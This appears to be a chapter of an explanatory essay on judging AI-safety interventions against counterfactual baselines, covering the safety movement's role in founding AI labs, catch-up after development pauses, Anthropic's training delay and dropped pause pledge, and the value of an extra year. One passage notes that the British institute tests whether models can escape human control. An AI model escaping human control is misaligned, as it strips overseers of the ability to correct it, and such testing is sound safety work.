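There is good evidence that the AI safety movement played a part in the founding and early funding of leading AI companies. In 2010, two of DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference run by the institute now called MIRI. OpenAI's founders gave concern about the dangers of AI as one reason for starting the company in 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a leading voice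 in the movement, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, but he was also teasing a prominent critic of his company, which is a reason to discount his claim a little.

This evidence shows involvement, but the size of the effect depends on who else would have stepped in. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by the end of 2013 both Google and Facebook had hired leading neural network researchers. Large companies would therefore have spent heavily on neural networks with or without DeepMind. It is less clear that they would have aimed for general intelligence, or invested so early in very large language models.

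#### Manheim's alternative history

David Manheim has written an alternative history in which Yudkowsky never influenced the future founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and those companies never existed. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software. The first model with a trillion parameters arrives years later than it did in reality, and nobody trains models with general intelligence in mind. Engineers treat each failure as a fault to patch. Around 2027, companies notice what larger models can do and spend billions of dollars training them on much better chips. By 2028, AI has mostly caught up with the AI 2027 scenario, but hardly anyone has worked on controlling it.

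Manheim argues that a world without the movement would not necessarily have had more time to prepare, because if chips improve while nobody trains large models, progress can be very fast once somebody does. He acknowledges that a story is not evidence. His story also relies on a second change, in which pressure from European regulators leads ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, to license its technology to other firms. This licensing greatly increases the supply of chips and has no obvious connection to the movement. Without the licensing, the catch-up would be slower, and the movement's absence would have left more time to prepare.

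One reader replied that the world of 2025 would have looked much the same without Yudkowsky or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind and less work on AI safety. Films, philosophy courses and chess computers had already made thinking machines a familiar idea, and many other people were looking for investors. Manheim objected that this treats technology as predetermined. Investors neglected solar power for decades although it already worked, so a promising technology can go without backers for a long time. Both views are guesses, but the reader's guess requires fewer things to have happened differently.

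#### Would the benefits have come anyway?

Sceptics apply the same reasoning to the movement's achievements. They think governments would have set up AI safety institutes anyway once chatbots became famous. They also think companies would have paid for *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, because customers dislike products that nobody understands. One sceptic noted that the Australian government, when explaining its plans for an institute, mostly mentioned deepfake pornography and jobs rather than human extinction.

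The sceptics have a stronger case with the AI safety institutes. Britain announced the first one in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the sudden public interest in AI would probably have led several countries to create some official body even without the movement. The movement's influence is easier to see in the British institute's work, which includes testing whether models can help make biological weapons or escape human control. A body created only in response to deepfakes and job losses would have had little reason to run those tests.

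For interpretability, the sceptics' explanation has to pass a hoop test. If customer demand were the main cause, all the large AI companies should do a lot of this research, since they all have customers. In one rough count of citations, the research was concentrated at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with less at OpenAI and very little elsewhere. Chris Olah, who named mechanistic interpretability and did much to establish it, was also close to the movement years before he co-founded Anthropic. Customer demand might have produced the same research eventually, but it hasn't yet done so at most of these companies.

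A fair account has to measure the harm and the benefit against the same baseline. Suppose the movement brought powerful AI forward by one year and serious safety research forward by five. Researchers then have four extra years before powerful AI arrives. But they gained five early years, with few people and weak models to study, and lost one late year, with many people and models close to the dangerous ones. If the late year would have produced more than five times as much useful work as an early one, the movement did more harm than good. An evaluator can't use the size of today's field to estimate how much work the lost year would have produced, because without the movement far fewer people would have been working in it.

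## Whether the change lasts

A policy that slows AI for a year can at first look identical to one that slows it permanently. Evaluators therefore have to judge how an effect will change over time, as well as how large it is now.

### Four forms of long-run change

Suppose a company's best ECI score rises by b points a year, so its baseline gain after t years is bt. The company halts work for L years and resumes at date T. Its later path could take several forms:

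- **Lasting delay:** b(t − L). Growth returns to its old rate, and the company never makes up the lost time.
- **Catch-up:** bt − bL·exp(−k(t − T)). Growth is faster than before for a while, and a larger k closes the gap sooner.
- **Changed growth rate:** b(t − L) + d(t − T). The new slope is b + d, so the gap keeps widening if d is negative.
- **Changed destination:** Progress ends somewhere else, for example because a treaty permanently caps the size of training runs.

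The table applies the first three to a company that gains 14 ECI points a year and halts for six months. In the catch-up row, half the gap closes each year (k = ln 2, or about 0.69). In the last row, the company gains 12 points a year after the halt instead of 14.

| Points below the baseline | When the halt ends | One year later | Two years later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting delay | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
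| Catch-up | 7 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.2 |
| Changed growth rate | 7 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

Two years after the halt, a lasting delay and catch-up differ by only 5.25 points. In the earlier eight-model example, the prediction interval was ±5.1 points two years after the last model, so an evaluator would struggle to tell the two outcomes apart even then. If the pause lasted only two weeks, the chart could not distinguish them.

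The difference still matters a great deal to anyone trying to delay a particular danger. With catch-up, the delay shrinks from six months to three after one year, and to less than six days after five. People therefore gain nearly six months to prepare for models that can design a biological weapon if that ability would have arrived soon after the halt, but less than a week if it was five years away.

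A change in the long-run outcome may not appear in capability scores. Two worlds could reach the same ECI score on the same day even if only one had reliable ways to control its models.

### Months or points?

An evaluator's verdict can depend on whether they measure the gap in months or in points if progress is accelerating, but not if it is steady.

Suppose the baseline rate starts at 14 points a year and rises steadily by 14 every year. A company halts for the first six months, which leaves it 8.75 points behind. Whether this gap grows depends on what causes the acceleration. If the company's own AI speeds up its research, the halt also delays that AI, and the whole path shifts six months later. If the acceleration comes from outside, such as from investment that keeps growing during the halt, the company resumes at the higher rate and the gap in points stays the same.

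| Cause of the acceleration | When the halt ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own AI | 8.75 points, 6 months | 15.75 points, 6 months | 22.75 points, 6 months |
| Outside investment | 8.75 points, 6 months | 8.75 points, 3.2 months | 8.75 points, 2.2 months |

The company in the top row seems to fall further behind when measured in points, but in months it has a lasting delay. The company in the bottom row has a lasting loss in points but is catching up in months. Months are the better unit for judging how much time people gain before AI reaches a given level, while points are better for comparing what models can do on a given date, such as the day a law expires.

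### Why progress might jump after a pause

The main argument for expecting catch-up is that chips and ideas accumulate while development stops. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train models with far more computing power. Researchers call this stored-up potential a *hardware overhang*. A sudden jump in capabilities could leave the world less safe than steady progress would, because safety researchers would have less time to study models at each level and the public would have less time to adapt.

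The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause:

lasting delay = length of pause × (1 − share of progress from inputs that keep growing)

At the Epoch AI growth rates used earlier for the chip controls, compute accounts for about 58% of progress (on a logarithmic scale) and better methods account for the rest. If chips kept accumulating during a six-month pause but research on methods stopped, developers could later make up about 3.5 months of the delay, and the other 2.5 months would be lasting. If research continued too, they could make up nearly all six months.

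#### What happened to other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* is the broadest search for past examples. A researcher looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a clear upward trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back towards the trend because some important input had improved during the pause.

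Only the land speed record came close. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. The war had diverted industry to other uses, but it had also led engineers to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before progress stopped again, just short of the old trend.

Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause came because engineers had to make three changes at once to produce the fourth generation, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Their history is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

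The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing improved during those years, so alcohol might have been much cheaper when it became legal again. AI Impacts found no price data good enough to check this, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it. That makes a sudden fall in prices unlikely, although people may also have drunk less because the ban ended during the Depression, when many had less to spend.

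Readers of the forum version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* suggested warships as another case. The author replied that the US navy may have shown a similar pattern between the world wars, but found none in the other great powers' navies. A navy's size also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels.

AI Impacts concludes that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. The "several hundred graphs" behind this conclusion are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because most of those technologies never had a pause that came from an outside cause and later ended completely. Among the cases described here, only land speed and alcohol clearly had such a pause, and one of the two partly caught up afterward.

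#### Why jumps may be rare

AI Impacts offers three explanations. The first is that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules remain tighter than before the halt.

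A ban also drives away investors and staff. Investors can return quickly, but students who chose another career during a five-year ban will not all switch to AI afterward. AI companies are also among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a long ban would slow the improvement of chips. Losing record-breaking cars as customers would not have slowed the improvement of jet engines, because those cars made up almost none of the market.

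A commenter on AI Impacts objects that most technologies are held back by how hard they are to research, while AI may be held back by compute, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. This is a good reason to expect more catch-up after a pause in AI than in the historical cases. But cheaper chips account for only part of the growth in compute. The rest comes from companies spending more each year, which they might not do under a ban.

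All three explanations concern long bans that cover a whole industry. When one company pauses for a few weeks, its investors and staff stay, its chip orders continue, and the pause ends completely. The historical record therefore gives much less reason to doubt that progress catches up after the pauses companies have made.

#### Six weeks can shrink to three days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, modelled the effect and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Research continues during the six weeks, so the later training run presumably starts with better methods.

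Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the policy stayed in place throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all office work |
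|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait applied to every new model can cause a longer-lasting delay than a one-time six-week postponement, because the wait directly slows the process by which one model helps build the next. The postponement leaves that process running.

Even so, much of the waiting time is recovered. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models are needed to reach a much higher level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but Lifland's longer estimate of the total delay is only about 28 days. Much of the difference is probably because older models can keep helping with research during each wait.

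These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and both writers want much longer slowdowns than Anthropic has offered. Outsiders can't check the six weeks because, as the blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November start date. The best corroboration is a legal filing from 26 October, in which a false statement could have legal consequences. In it, Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it had recently delayed a pretraining run by more than a month.

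### Significance, persistence and contingency

A policy can last for decades and still make little difference, if the same thing would have happened without it. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, separate these questions. *Significance* is the average value a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and *persistence* is how long it lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that duration due to a particular action. The action's value is then:

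value = significance × persistence × contingency

For the law in the previous section, significance is five incidents a year and persistence is 20 years. Only contingency depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the campaign. Contingency is 100% if nobody else would have won the law, and 10% if another group would have won it two years later. If there was a 70% chance of that later win and a 30% chance of no law, contingency is 37%.

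An advocate who says only that the law "prevented 100 incidents over 20 years" assumes 100% contingency. The formula also needs a realistic persistence figure. If legislators had a 30% chance of repealing the law each year, it would last a little over three years on average and prevent about 17 incidents, even at 100% contingency.

MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic that won't suit every case. One difficulty is that the factors can depend on each other. A strict law may prevent more incidents each year than a mild one, but its strictness may also make it more likely to be repealed.

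### A pledge that lasted 29 months

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This was an unusually strong promise, but on 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy without it. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

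Companies can abandon a promise like this much more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. AI Impacts expects temporary bans to become permanent because their supporters stay organised and the status quo favours them. A voluntary pledge, however, depends on the company it restricts. The burden on the company is light while models are far from meeting the condition for pausing and grows as they approach it, so the company is most likely to drop the pledge when it would start to matter. An evaluator who averages how long such pledges last, including the years when they required little, will overestimate how often they lead to a pause.

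The effect of dropping the pledge depends on what Anthropic would have done if it had kept it. If its safeguards would have met the old standard throughout 2026, dropping the pledge made no difference that year. If they would have fallen short in the summer and forced a four-month pause, the new policy removed that pause. The company's internal assessments might show which is more likely, but with the pledge still in place, Anthropic might have worked harder on its safeguards or interpreted the standard more generously.

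Other effects of the 2023 policy outlasted the pledge. GovAI credits frameworks like it as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 makes publishing a framework compulsory, so publication no longer depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added regular risk reports with external review.

Anthropic still showed some interest in slowing down after it dropped the pledge. Nine months later, it delayed a training run and adopted the waiting period. Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, rather than on written capability levels and safeguards as the 2023 promise did, so it is much harder for outsiders to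 tell whether it has been met.

### How a delay changes the whole future

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of human life at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. An *advancement* moves the curve earlier, and a *delay* moves it later. A *speed-up* compresses the curve, and a *slow-down* stretches it. A *gain* raises it by a fixed amount at every later date.

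The value of a delay depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, a delay of L years replaces L years at the final level of value with L years at today's level. If humanity's own technology causes the end, the delay may postpone the end too, in which case humanity would get L extra years at today's level.

The table gives Ord's approximations for small changes. In the example, life has a value of 1 unit a year today and 10 units a year at the end. The delay lasts one year, and the gain is 0.01 units a year for 1,000 years.

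| Change | Effect on total value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, fixed end date | −(final value − present value) × L | −9 |
| Delay, end date moves too | + present value × L | +1 |
| Gain | + yearly gain × duration | +10 |

The first two results have opposite signs although the delay is the same. Neither depends directly on how long humanity lasts, because a delay shifts every later date but adds or removes only L years. A gain is worth more the longer the future lasts, so even a tiny permanent improvement can outweigh a year's delay. Someone who expects a very long future should therefore care more about the outcome of AI development than about its timing.

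Ord also shows how an apparently permanent change in speed can be only a change in timing. People invented agriculture independently in at least five places, so any one invention mostly brought forward something that would have happened anyway. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its invention may have lastingly changed the speed of progress. Similarly, if a treaty slows AI but growth returns to its old rate after the treaty lapses, the treaty has caused a delay, however slow progress was while it lasted.

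Delays at the frontier should also last longer than delays among followers. In a forum comment, *That's an interesting and unusual argument for progress*, Ord suggests that advances are more permanent if they happen at the frontier of knowledge. A follower that loses six months can catch up by copying the leaders, but if all the leading companies stop, they have no one ahead of them to copy.

### What an extra year is worth

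Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers use the time to make progress on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

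Ord's example can show how much the condition matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI soon ends humanity, and a 90% chance that it leads to a good future with a fixed end date. A year's delay in which nobody does anything useful has an expected value of:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −8

Suppose researchers use the year to cut the risk from 10% to 5%. If the future lasts 1,000 years at 10 units a year, it is worth 10,000 units, and the lower risk is worth 5% of that, or 500. A cut of only 0.08 percentage points would justify the delay. Someone who counts only the next 50 years would value the future at 500 units and need a cut of 1.6 points. The 5-point cut exceeds both thresholds, so the delay is worthwhile in both cases unless researchers waste the year.

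The loss of 8 units is probably an overestimate for a pause in frontier development, because Ord's delay holds back every kind of progress at once. During a pause, people could keep finding uses for existing models, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues could drive years of economic growth. But some benefits would arrive too late for some people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

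#### How much can researchers do in a year?

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. The American lead is much too short for that, so it would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right, a one-year delay might only cut the risk from 10% to 9.5%. In the example, that would still justify the delay for someone who counts the next 1,000 years, but not for someone who counts only the next 50.

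A short delay could also be worth more than the research done during it. Lifland wants developers to pause soon, partly to show China that the US is serious and to gain time for negotiations. If a one-year pause raised the chance of a ten-year agreement, most of its value could come from the agreement.

Amodei's argument implies that the timing of a pause also matters, since researchers learn more from stronger models. Catch-up after a pause is another reason to wait, because the delay from a pause long before the dangerous level may be gone by the time models reach it. But a late pause still has to begin before that level, and nobody knows exactly where it is.

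The extra research also needs its own baseline. If a company would have assigned 100 people to safety anyway, a year's delay adds 100 person-years before the dangerous model arrives. It adds fewer if the company cuts its safety budget because revenue has fallen. And if researchers increasingly rely on AI for their own experiments, holding back better models will slow safety work too. Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of this problem by exempting research on alignment and security. This resembles Ord's suggestion in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* to advance some kinds of progress relative to others instead of trying to change the speed of everything.

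The rule for ending a pause affects how well developers use the pause. If it ends on a fixed date, they can resume without having achieved anything. Anthropic says it postponed its training run to improve security and alignment, but the company alone decides when that work is good enough. It could make the decision easier to check by publishing in advance the safety results it needs to start training and letting its outside evaluators confirm that it has achieved them.
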